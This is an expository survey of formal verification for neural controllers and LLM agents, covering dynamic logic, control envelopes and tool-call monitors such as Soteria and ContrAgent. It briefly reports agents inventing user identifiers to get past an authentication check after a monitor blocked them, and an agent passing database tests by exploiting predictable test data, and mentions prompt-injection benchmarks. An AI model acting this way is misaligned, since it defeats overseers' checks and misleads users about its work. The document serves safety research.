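Suppose we know only that the booking assistant will cancel or phone, because its software accepts no other command. By the axiom for choice, anything that both actions guarantee is guaranteed whichever one the assistant takes. So [cancel ∪ phone]¬(b ∧ r) is true in s0, and the customer will not end up with both the booking and the refund, whatever behaviour training produced.

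This guarantee mostly protects the company, but [cancel ∪ phone](b ∨ r ∨ l) is also true and is more useful to the customer. The only outcome with neither a booking nor a refund is c2, and in c2 the log contains the request. A customer left with neither therefore always has a record to support a complaint. This second guarantee depends on the interface preventing the assistant from sending cancellation requests that leave no log entry.

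The general principle is *refinement*. As defined in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), a program α refines a program β in a given state if, starting there, β can reach every state that α can reach. Any φ that is true in every state β can reach is then also true in every state α can reach, so [β]φ implies [α]φ. Here β is the loose specification, cancel ∪ phone, and α is whatever the trained assistant does.

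Refinement does not preserve possibilities. For example, the formula ⟨cancel ∪ phone⟩l is true in s0, but an assistant that always phones never creates a log entry. That assistant would ensure b ∨ r, though the loose specification does not guarantee it.

### Underspecification and nondeterminism

The description "cancels or phones" fits an assistant that always cancels, one that always phones, and one that tosses a coin each time. This is called *underspecification* because the description leaves open which of several behaviours the agent has, even if the agent's behaviour is completely fixed. The service's condition, by contrast, causes nondeterminism because it gives a single action several possible outcomes.

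We can ignore the difference when working out what is true after one action, but not when comparing several occasions. Let A be whatever the assistant does in s0. If it always does the same thing there, [A]l ∨ [A]¬l is true, though we don't know which half is. If it picks randomly between cancelling and phoning, A is cancel ∪ phone and both halves are false.

If we know an assistant is determinate, one trial in s0 shows whether it will leave a log entry whenever it is in s0. We can't predict the coin-tosser's next trial from one trial in this way. For both assistants, the service's condition may change, so we can't infer from the trial whether the next customer will get a refund.

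Treating an underspecified agent as nondeterministic is safe because the resulting guarantees hold for every candidate. But it discards information, such as the fact that a determinate assistant treats two customers in exactly the same situation alike.

### What the weights fix

If the description of an agent includes everything known about the agent, a specification can use only what the description fixes. The developer of a neural network knows its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A description that includes the weights determines the network's output for any given input. If the description includes only the training goal, the instructions and the interface, a specification can also use the weights.

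A trained network's weights do not determine what happens after the output, such as whether the service pays the refund. People also cannot simply read off from the weights what the network will do in every case. But one can sometimes prove that the output stays within a loose specification for every input in some range. The network then inherits the specification's guarantees by refinement. The best-developed examples are controllers of vehicles and other physical systems.

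### Differential dynamic logic and control envelopes

Differential dynamic logic (dL), which Platzer set out in 2008, extends dynamic logic to systems that combine computation with physical motion. It keeps PDL's operators and its four ways of building larger events, but the simple events are now changes to numerical variables:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | x takes the value of e |
| x := ∗ | x takes any value |
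| x′ = e & Q | x changes continuously at rate e, for any length of time during which Q stays true |

Prebet and colleagues illustrate the logic with a deliberately unrealistic car. Its position p must stay positive, and its controller chooses the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The system consists of two programs:

- ctrl is v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0)
- plant is t := 0; (p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T)

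The program ctrl allows any velocity that would keep the position positive for the next T seconds. It is a *control envelope*, a nondeterministic program that describes a whole family of permitted controllers. The program plant describes the motion, with t as a clock. The safety claim is:

(T > 0 ∧ p > 0) → [(ctrl; plant)∗] p > 0

The proof uses p > 0 as an invariant:

1. Suppose p > 0 at the start of a cycle. After ctrl, p + Tv > 0.
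2. After t seconds of motion, where t ≤ T, the position is p + tv.
3. If v is zero or positive, p + tv is at least p. If v is negative, p + tv is at least p + Tv. Both are positive.
4. So each cycle preserves p > 0, and by induction any number of cycles does.

The motion may stop at any moment up to T, so the claim covers positions during a cycle as well as at its end. It also covers any number of cycles, so it has no time limit. But a car that never moves satisfies the claim. The envelope ensures safety and leaves other aims, such as comfort or saving energy, to training.

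### Replacing the envelope with a network

VerSAILLE is a method for putting a trained network in the place of the envelope without losing the guarantee. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced it. It has three steps:

1. Prove in dL that the envelope is safe, using an invariant.
2. Derive from the envelope a *controller monitor*, a formula that compares the values before and after a control decision and is true only if the envelope permits the decision.
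3. Ask a network verifier whether any input satisfies the invariant but leads to an output that violates the monitor.

If there is no such input, the system is safe with the network in control. For the simple car, the network must satisfy p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0, where v⁺ is the velocity it outputs for position p. This condition concerns only the network, since motion and repetition no longer appear in it. If T is one second, a network that outputs −p/2 passes, because p − p/2 is positive whenever p is. A network that always outputs −1 fails when 0 < p ≤ 1, although a one-cycle test from p = 5 would not reveal the problem.

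Teuber and colleagues justify the last step by representing the network as a dL program that computes exactly the same outputs. If the network passes the check, this program refines the envelope in every state where the invariant is true. The system starts in such a state and each cycle ends in another such state, so the network runs only in states that the check covered.

A network that fails the check may still be safe, because an envelope may exclude actions that would have turned out well. Passing the check guarantees safety only if the equations of motion are accurate enough.

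In realistic cases, the formulas are harder to check. A car's braking distance depends on the square of its speed, for example, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed logical form. Teuber and colleagues' second contribution, Mosaic, bridges this difference:

1. It divides the possible inputs into regions, so that the question about each region has a form that existing verifiers accept.
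2. It replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations, chosen so that the verifier cannot miss a violation.
3. It checks whether each reported violation is real or only a result of the approximation.

The third step relies on the structure of *ReLU* networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive inputs unchanged. Each reported violation lies in a region of inputs where no neuron switches between these two modes, so the network is linear there. A general-purpose solver can then check the original nonlinear condition on that region. The resulting method is *sound*, meaning it never approves a network that violates the condition, and *complete*, meaning it always reaches an answer with enough time.

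Dividing the inputs carefully can greatly reduce the number of separate questions for the verifier. In the aircraft example below, straightforward rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion questions, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

### Aircraft and cars

The main case study in 2024 was a system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, for example by climbing or descending. It uses a different network depending on its previous advice, and each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. An earlier dL proof supplied the envelope. Teuber and colleagues checked every input in the system's operating range where the other aircraft is flying level, but they did not check advice that no action is needed.

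| Previous advice | Time for full analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | 21 minutes | Proved safe |
| Do not descend | 17 minutes | Proved safe |
| Six others, to climb or descend at a given rate | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each | Unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 regions of violations each |

In one of the unsafe cases, the system tells the pilot to climb, then reverses its advice, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The two successful proofs do not show that a whole flight is safe, because the advice given now determines which network runs next. Even the networks that passed had violations when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

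Prebet and colleagues applied the method in 2025 to a car that must not hit the car in front. They trained two networks, and neither passed. For the first, the verifier found 14,917 regions of violations in 3.6 hours. Simulations starting from these regions led to 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. Cars in the training traffic rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn to respond. When the car in front did brake hard, the car it controlled crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

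Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where sudden braking was common. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. But the verifier found 11,059 regions of violations in 1.9 hours, and simulations started in those regions produced 8,713 such crashes.

A thousand runs without a crash are good evidence that the crash rate is below about 0.3% for starting states chosen in the same way, but they are not evidence that every starting state is safe. The verifier searches for the unsafe states that such a sample is likely to miss.

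### Joining the two proofs

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give the same strategy a more general form. Let N be the trained network, ψ a loose specification of it, and Φ(f) the claim that the whole system is safe with f as its controller. They prove:

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f (ψ(f) → Φ(f))

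A network verifier proves the first part. The second part is a theorem about *every* controller that satisfies ψ, and one can prove it before training begins. Safety therefore does not require knowing which behaviour training will produce.

In their simplest example, a car must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind can shift by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in velocity. If both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, ψ requires that:

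|f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

For instance, if both readings are 1, the output can be anything between −2.25 and 0.25. Any network that stays within this band keeps the car on the road forever.

Their second example is a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons that chooses drug doses from five measurements of a patient. The specification requires that the current concentration of the drug plus the peak from the new dose never exceed a safe limit. The proof that meeting this specification keeps the patient below the limit at all times takes about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq. It assumes a simple model in which the body is a single volume of blood.

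Daggitt and colleagues, including Teuber, report that the earlier work on VerSAILLE combined its two proofs by hand. Their language, Vehicle, translates one specification for both the network verifier and the theorem prover, so the two cannot prove things about different formulas. However, the theorem prover still has to accept the network verifier's answer without checking it. Vehicle also cannot yet use the verifiers that handle nonlinear specifications, such as the one based on Mosaic.

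### The scale of network verification

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Most tools therefore start with fast approximations, which calculate an upper and a lower bound for each neuron, layer by layer.

Such bounds can lose information. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes x + y and x − y and then adds the results. The sum is 2x, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a method that keeps only the range of each intermediate result gives −2 to 2 for both, and therefore −4 to 4 for their sum. If safety requires the sum to stay below 3, this method cannot prove that it does. More precise methods track how the results depend on the inputs. If that is not enough, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases, for example by whether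 a neuron's input is positive or negative, and the number of cases can double with each neuron.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual competition for verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, which solved 3,108, was written in two months with an AI coding assistant. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, whose architecture is closer to that of language models, had only about 70,000 parameters.

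These sizes are not directly comparable with the 270 neurons in the aircraft networks. Most of the image problems are about whether small changes to *one* image can change its classification, so they cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A safety proof for a controller must cover every state the system might reach. The competition's set of problems about entire state spaces of control systems uses networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

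Verifiers can also make mistakes. In the competition, the winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer and the tool in fourth place gave 94. The organizers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check, which would also let theorem provers rely on the tools' results.

### Why language-model agents are harder

Language models are much larger than these controllers, and the number of possible inputs also makes them hard to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that proving a property for all inputs is feasible only if the inputs have a compact formal description, such as a grammar. Otherwise, a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token messages.

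Existing results for language models are therefore narrower. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of the 2019 model GPT-2. The proof covers only a stated set of inputs, outside which there is a known counterexample, and it applies to a specially constructed circuit, not the model's original mechanism. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies parts of a 1.1-billion-parameter model but explicitly does not claim a guarantee for all inputs. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), guarantees for large language models generally concern the software around the model, a distribution of prompts, a set of tests or a record of actions, not the network's worst case.

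Guarantees about a single prompt are possible for much larger models. A language model's weights fix a probability for each possible next token, so they also fix the probability of each complete response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate bounds on the probability that a response satisfies a given test. The method explores the most probable responses first and tracks how much probability remains unexplored. Suppose that, for one customer's message, the explored responses in which the assistant phones have a total probability of 0.90, and those in which it cancels have a total of 0.04. The remaining 0.06 is unexplored, so the assistant phones with a probability between 0.90 and 0.96. Wadhwa and colleagues tested the method on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The bounds apply to only one prompt, so a differently worded message requires a new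 calculation.

VerSAILLE requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each action and a short formula for safety, and even a much faster verifier would still need both. Engineers have both for a car on a straight road. An agent that sends emails, edits files and uses websites acts on people and software for which nobody has comparable equations. Its safety requirements are also hard to express as formulas, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Instead, they use tests that a program can run, so their guarantees are only as good as those tests.

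The booking assistant is an easier case, because its model is small and b ∨ r is a short formula for "the customer has a booking or a refund". Only phoning guarantees this in s0, so an envelope for that formula would permit only phoning there. Proving that a language model stays within that envelope would mean showing that no customer message could make it cancel. Having the surrounding software block cancellation requests in s0 is much easier and requires no knowledge of the weights.

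## Contracts on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model only produces text. The software around it treats part of that text as a *tool call*, a request to run a named function with certain arguments, such as a request to cancel booking 123. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or replies to the user. Since the agent affects other systems only through these calls, a specification of the agent can focus on them.

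A session leaves a *trace*, a finite sequence of tool calls, each recorded with its tool, arguments and result. Each call is an event described by what the agent does. A specification can give each call a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. It can also restrict the order of calls, for example by requiring the agent to check the service's status before cancelling anything.

### Assumptions and guarantees

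What an agent can guarantee usually depends on how its tools behave. An *assume-guarantee contract* states this dependence explicitly. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply the standard definition to agents. Let A be the set of behaviours in which the surroundings meet the assumption, G the set in which the guarantee is true, and ⟦M⟧ the set of behaviours that the agent M can produce. M satisfies the contract if:

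⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā

Here Ā contains every behaviour outside A. So in each behaviour of the agent, either the guarantee is true or the assumption is false.

Suppose the booking assistant also has a tool that reports the service's condition. The contract's assumption is that every report is accurate, that the condition stays the same until the next call, and that cancelling and phoning have the effects listed in the booking table. Its guarantee is b ∨ r, so the customer must always have a booking or a refund. An assistant that cancels only directly after a report of no refund fault satisfies the contract, because cancelling brings the refund if the service is normal and leaves the booking active if the system is down. An assistant that cancels without checking does not satisfy it, because a refund fault can lead to c2 while the assumption is true.

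The contract requires nothing of the agent when the assumption A is false. If no behaviour meets A, every agent satisfies the contract, just as [a]φ is vacuously true when a cannot occur. ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' monitoring system, therefore checks that A is not empty. It also checks that G ∪ Ā is not empty, since otherwise no agent could satisfy the contract.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

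He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, add a plan that a program verifies before the agent makes any call. Their system, Soteria, uses two kinds of specification. A *tool contract* gives the precondition and postcondition of a single tool. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number. A *policy specification* is a first-order formula about the whole trace. One airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the customer has not yet flown any part of the reservation, which becomes:

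∀c ∈ Cancel ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true)

Here c is any call that cancels a reservation, c′ is a call that checks for flown flights, and c′ ≺ c means that c′ comes before c. The formula requires every cancellation to follow a check of the same reservation that found no flown flights. It does not limit how much earlier the check can be, so a check from the start of a long conversation would satisfy it even if a flight had departed since then.

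Another formula requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation, which stops the model from inventing one. By itself, this formula would still permit a refund of twice the ticket price, because a doubled price also derives from the lookup.

Given a task, a language model writes a plan in the form of a graph, whose edges are tool calls with conditions for making them. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, calculates the time since booking and cancels if that is at most 24 hours. The program verifier Dafny then checks that:

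- every call meets its tool's precondition,
- the plan cannot get stuck before it reaches an end, and
- every path through the plan satisfies every policy specification.

For each stage s of the plan, Soteria keeps a formula Σ(s) that describes what is known at that stage. If a condition g leads from s to a call with precondition P, Dafny must prove Σ(s) ∧ g → P. After the call, the tool's postcondition becomes part of what is known. The example plan fails because it never checks whether any flights have already been flown, so the model must revise it. The model may retry up to eight times.

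Plans can also include verified sub-plans for standard procedures, and the proof then relies only on the sub-plans' contracts. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the limit with sub-plans available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The model may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each proposed call against the specifications, given the trace so far, and blocks any call that would violate them. The model can then see from the plan which steps remain. After each call, the monitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition. If the result does not satisfy it, the monitor stops the task, because the proof about the plan relied on that postcondition.

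He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They compared it with the models alone and with three existing safeguards: NeMo Guardrails, in which a second model judges each action, and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check whether the agent follows rules as it runs. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

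| Benchmark | Model alone: completed | Model alone: completed without a violation | Best comparison method: completed without a violation | Soteria: completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with files and documents (43 tasks) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

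Soteria had no violations with any model, while the best comparison method complied in 93% of tasks. Soteria's result is expected, because its monitor blocks exactly the violations that the evaluation counts. He et al. also corrected some wrongly encoded specifications while auditing the results. The completion rates are better evidence, because the benchmarks score the outcome separately. On the long tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.6 alone completed more than Soteria did if completions that broke a rule are included.

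Most of the measured gain came from the monitor. Gemini 3 Flash with verified plans and sub-plans completed 62% of the airline tasks, but only 38% without a violation. Adding the monitor removed all the violations and left the total at 62%. Verifying the plan without a monitor raised the rate of compliant completions by only two percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and not at all for Gemini. No configuration used the monitor without a plan, so the comparison does not show how much a plan adds to the monitor.

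### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

ContrAgent has no planning stage. It expresses each contract in a temporal logic for finite traces, with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and converts the contract into a small automaton that reads the trace one call at a time. The same automaton can block calls during a session or evaluate a recorded session afterwards.

A monitor has to judge a trace before it is complete. On an unfinished trace, a formula is either true or false so far, and that value is either final or could change as the trace continues. Xiao and colleagues use these four cases to define three verdicts on a contract.

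| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | No continuation can meet the assumption | The authorization service has supplied invalid data |
| Fail | The assumption can still be true, but no continuation can make the guarantee true | The agent proposes a $50 refund when the limit is $42 |
| Active | Neither of these | The agent has issued a refund but has not yet sent the required confirmation |

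"Fail" can later change to "idle" if the assumption turns out to be false. But the monitor must decide about the $50 refund before the tool runs, so it cannot wait until the assumption has been checked.

A refund above the limit is a violation as soon as it happens, so blocking the call prevents it. But no unfinished trace violates the confirmation requirement, "always, after a refund, eventually a confirmation", because the confirmation could still come. ContrAgent reminds the agent of such obligations and gives the verdict "fail" if the session ends before the agent meets them. A contract can instead require the confirmation to be the next call. The monitor can then reject any other call, but it cannot make the model produce the confirmation. Soteria verifies that every successful path through the plan includes the follow-up, and checks again when the task ends.

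Xiao and colleagues, two of whom work at Sponsio Labs, the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of, tested the system on four benchmarks. SOPBench has customer-service tasks in seven areas, some of which the policy permits and others which it forbids. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 tasks per area, the averages were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
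| Model without the policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the policy in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. SOPBench's policies come in a structured form that converts directly into contracts, so these figures do not cover the harder step of interpreting an ordinary policy document.

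The AgentDojo benchmark tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models and found that contracts would have reduced the rate of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Contracts derived from the attacks reduced it to 1.7%, but they were tested on those same attacks. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these, for example, only changed what the agent wrote to the user.

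On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded sessions labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe sessions, and 97% of the sessions it flagged were unsafe. The fourth test used 4,464 recorded customer-service sessions from τ²-bench, the source of Soteria's airline and retail tasks. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four of its attempts, depending on the area, but none of them without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its successful sessions broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the rates of compliant completion in the three areas were 59%, 26% and 19%, so a compliance rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rules it covers.

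### How existing agents enforce their contracts

Both systems come from research groups. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 40 popular open-source agents, with 13.4 million lines of code between them. They examined 496 *call sites*, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. They classified each constraint by how strongly the program enforces it:

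| Level | Meaning | Example for the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The program asks the model to comply and never checks | "Do not cancel during a refund fault" |
| Code-checked | The program tests the condition and rejects or repairs violations | A monitor blocks cancellations during a fault |
| Capability-bound | The model has no means of violating the constraint | The assistant has no cancel tool |

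The last level depends on the agent's other tools. An assistant that has no cancel tool might still cancel through the company's website if it has a web browser.

Code doesn't show which checks are missing, so Weng and colleagues needed an independent account of what each call site should enforce. One language-model agent described the call site's purpose without mentioning its existing checks. A second derived the expected constraints from this description without seeing the code, and a third extracted the actual constraints from the code without seeing the expected ones. Three of the human authors reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments in total.

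Of the constraints the programs had, 78% were code-checked or capability-bound, but 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints were not fully met. Although 82% of call sites had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met all their expected constraints. Programs often checked the form of a reply and not its meaning. The research assistant STORM uses a model to check whether a topic is appropriate and approves the topic unless the reply begins with "No", so a reply of "no" in lower case counts as approval.

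The 5.3% figure counts partial coverage as a failure, and other analysts might expect somewhat different constraints. The other call sites are also not necessarily dangerous. Weng and colleagues found that 114 of the 1,697 gaps, about 7%, contributed to a path from a bad reply to actual harm. They traced these to 60 underlying faults and triggered 38 of them in tests. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, though 15 faults remained partly open.

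### Translating policies into formulas

Most policies are written in ordinary language and have to be translated into a formal language before a monitor can enforce them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies this translation as the main bottleneck. On a benchmark for PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases. For temporal logic, between 44.4% and 86.11% of translations were correct, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

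GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better, and Dantas and colleagues give the PDDL figures their lowest rating for certainty because they come from a single benchmark. The underlying problem does not depend on the exact rates. "Check the service's status before cancelling" could mean any of the following:

- At least one status check comes before the first cancellation.
- A status check comes directly before each cancellation.
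- A status check comes directly before each cancellation and reports no refund fault.

All three translate into valid formulas, but only the last supports the guarantee b ∨ r. A proof that the assistant satisfies either of the other two could be correct and still not protect the customer.

People therefore check the translations. A language model drafts Soteria's formulas, and He and colleagues compared the drafts with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced sets of 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They still found errors later. ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language for a person to review. This makes misreadings easier to notice, but it cannot reveal a rule that was mistakenly left out of the policy.

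### Blocking calls and completing tasks

Even with the right formulas, blocking can prevent an agent from finishing its task, because refinement does not preserve possibilities.

Dantas and colleagues report an extreme case from a 2026 study by Tanmay Sah and colleagues, which tested agents that carry out transactions for customers. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. The study used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Nobody has replicated the exact figures, and Dantas and colleagues again give the finding their lowest certainty rating.

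Enforcement does not always have this effect. Agent-C, which the survey also covers, intervenes while the model is writing a call and makes it produce a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Soteria's plan likewise gives the model a permitted next step, and ContrAgent's monitor reports why it blocked a call and what is missing.

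Whether an agent completes its task after a monitor blocks a call seems to depend on whether a permitted alternative exists and whether the model tries it. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the model did not try again after a block, although it could have. An evaluation of a monitor should therefore report how many tasks the agent completes safely, as well as how many unsafe calls the monitor blocks.

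### The case for three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks, however well designed, can make an agent safe. They distinguish three layers by when the information needed for the checks becomes available. Their example is a robot that visits residents of a care home and brings them water.

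| Layer | What it checks | When it can check this |
|---|---|---|
| User | The plan fits the user's intent and the rules | Before observing the surroundings |
| Operational | The robot is certified to act in these surroundings | After observing them and before moving |
| Functional | The movement is safe, for example without collisions | During the movement |

Each layer has a contract whose guarantee, which holds only with some probability, supplies the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F are the events that the three guarantees hold, all of them hold with probability P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O). With the paper's illustrative values, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. If only the separate probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 are known, adding up the chances of failure shows only that all three guarantees hold with probability at least 0.77.

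The argument has three premises:

1. Someone must authorize a plan before the agent acts, because actions are often irreversible.
2. Whether the surroundings are suitable depends on facts that the agent must observe.
3. Whether a movement is safe depends on a trajectory that does not exist until the agent moves.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either violates a premise or implicitly reconstructs the three stages inside one component. The second alternative makes the conclusion much weaker than the paper's title suggests, because a single monitor that runs checks at three different times counts as reconstructing the stages and so is not a counterexample. The premises support checking at several times. Separate components are easier to test and audit, which is a good reason to prefer them but does not show that they are necessary.

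The premises also fit a robot better than a booking assistant. Whether a cancellation complies with an airline's policy can depend on whether the customer has already flown, which the agent learns from a tool. The user layer cannot determine compliance before the agent has observed anything, so it can only verify that the plan includes the right check, as Soteria does. The functional layer has even less to do, because there is no movement to correct once the assistant has sent a cancellation request.

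The third premise needs qualification even for vehicles. Bensalem and colleagues accept that movement could be certified in advance with a worst-case envelope, but they consider such envelopes too conservative for practical use. However, the envelope Teuber and colleagues used for aircraft was loose enough for two trained networks to satisfy. Checks during flight would still be useful if the equations of motion were inaccurate.

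The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Each step of a session depends on earlier ones, so statistical methods for independent samples do not apply. If the same language model serves several layers, one error can make them all fail. Bensalem and colleagues list these as open problems and do not present their figures as certificates for a real system.

### Calls and their effects

Suppose a monitor blocks every cancellation that does not directly follow a report of no refund fault. If all calls pass through the monitor and it works correctly, every cancellation request that reaches the service will directly follow such a report. This holds for any model output and any state of the service, because the monitor only has to read the trace.

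The guarantee b ∨ r also depends on the contract's assumption about the tools. If a refund fault begins just after the status report, the customer can lose both the booking and the refund even though every call followed the rule. The same can happen if the report is wrong. Suppose the status tool misses one fault in ten and never raises a false alarm. With a 0.07 chance of a fault, it reports no fault with probability 0.93 + 0.007 = 0.937. If the assistant cancels after each such report, the monitor approves every cancellation, but about 0.75% of them (0.007/0.937) leave the customer without a booking or a refund.

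Checking the tool's result afterwards only partly helps. Soteria's postconditions describe what a tool returns, so a message that wrongly confirms a refund can satisfy them. ContrAgent can withhold a result that violates an assumption, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this does not undo what the tool has already done.

Someone who wants a guarantee that does not depend on the service should therefore state it as a limit on the assistant's calls. Removing the cancel tool, for example, ensures that the assistant never sends a cancellation request through it, however the service behaves. No limit on calls can guarantee the refund, because the service has to pay it.

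## Whether a proved guarantee holds in the world

In the booking model, cancel guarantees ¬(b ∧ r), because no customer has both the booking and the refund in c1, c2 or c3. Suppose that about once in a thousand requests, the real service pays the refund but fails to end the booking, a fault that the table omits. The proof of [cancel]¬(b ∧ r) is still valid, because it concerns only the three outcomes in the model, but the guarantee is false in the world.

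We can correct the model by adding a fourth outcome, c4, in which b, r and l are all true. Cancel then guarantees only l, since every combination of b and r can occur. We could not have learned from the original proof that c4 was missing.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three gaps. The *model gap* is the difference between the formal model and the world in which the agent acts. The *requirement gap* is the difference between the written requirements and what people want. An *evaluation gap* exists when a checker accepts a program that violates the requirements even within the model, and this is the only one of the three that a sound proof closes.

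The booking example has a requirement gap too. The fact r means the service has paid the refund, so it is true even if the money went to a bank account the customer had closed. A more accurate model of the service would not help, because the formula b ∨ r does not require the refund to reach the customer.

Both gaps can contribute to the same failure. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent whose task was to speed up a database. The agent noticed that the test data followed a predictable pattern, so it wrote a version that stored only a starting number and recomputed the data on request. This version was six times faster and passed every test. The requirements did not include keeping whatever users put in the database, and the test environment was wrongly built around predictable data.

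### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed the most ambitious response to the model gap. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which describes the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof or a bound on a probability that the system meets the specification relative to the world model

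Without a world model, one can verify only how the system's outputs depend on its inputs, and not what those outputs lead to. The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data |
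| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot inspect |
| 2 | Learned causal models with probabilities, which people test against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, which experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A world model may combine probabilities with sets of possible behaviours. For example, a model could assign a probability to each of the booking service's three conditions but list what the staff might do when the assistant phones without giving probabilities. The verifier must then check every behaviour on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for people and other complex systems, which are hard to predict with a model that is also easy to understand.

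A model of this kind can be imprecise and still correct, as long as it permits everything the world can do. The world then refines the model, and every guarantee of the form [a]φ about facts carries over. But a more permissive model supports fewer guarantees. Adding c4 makes the booking model safer to rely on and removes the guarantee that the customer cannot have both.

The model may also be wrong some of the time. Suppose that at each step, if it has been right so far, it is wrong with probability at most ε. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a policy proved safe for n steps is then safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the fault in the booking service, ε is 0.001, so the chance that no customer gets both the booking and the refund is at least 0.90 over 100 requests, but this lower bound falls to about 0.37 over 1,000.

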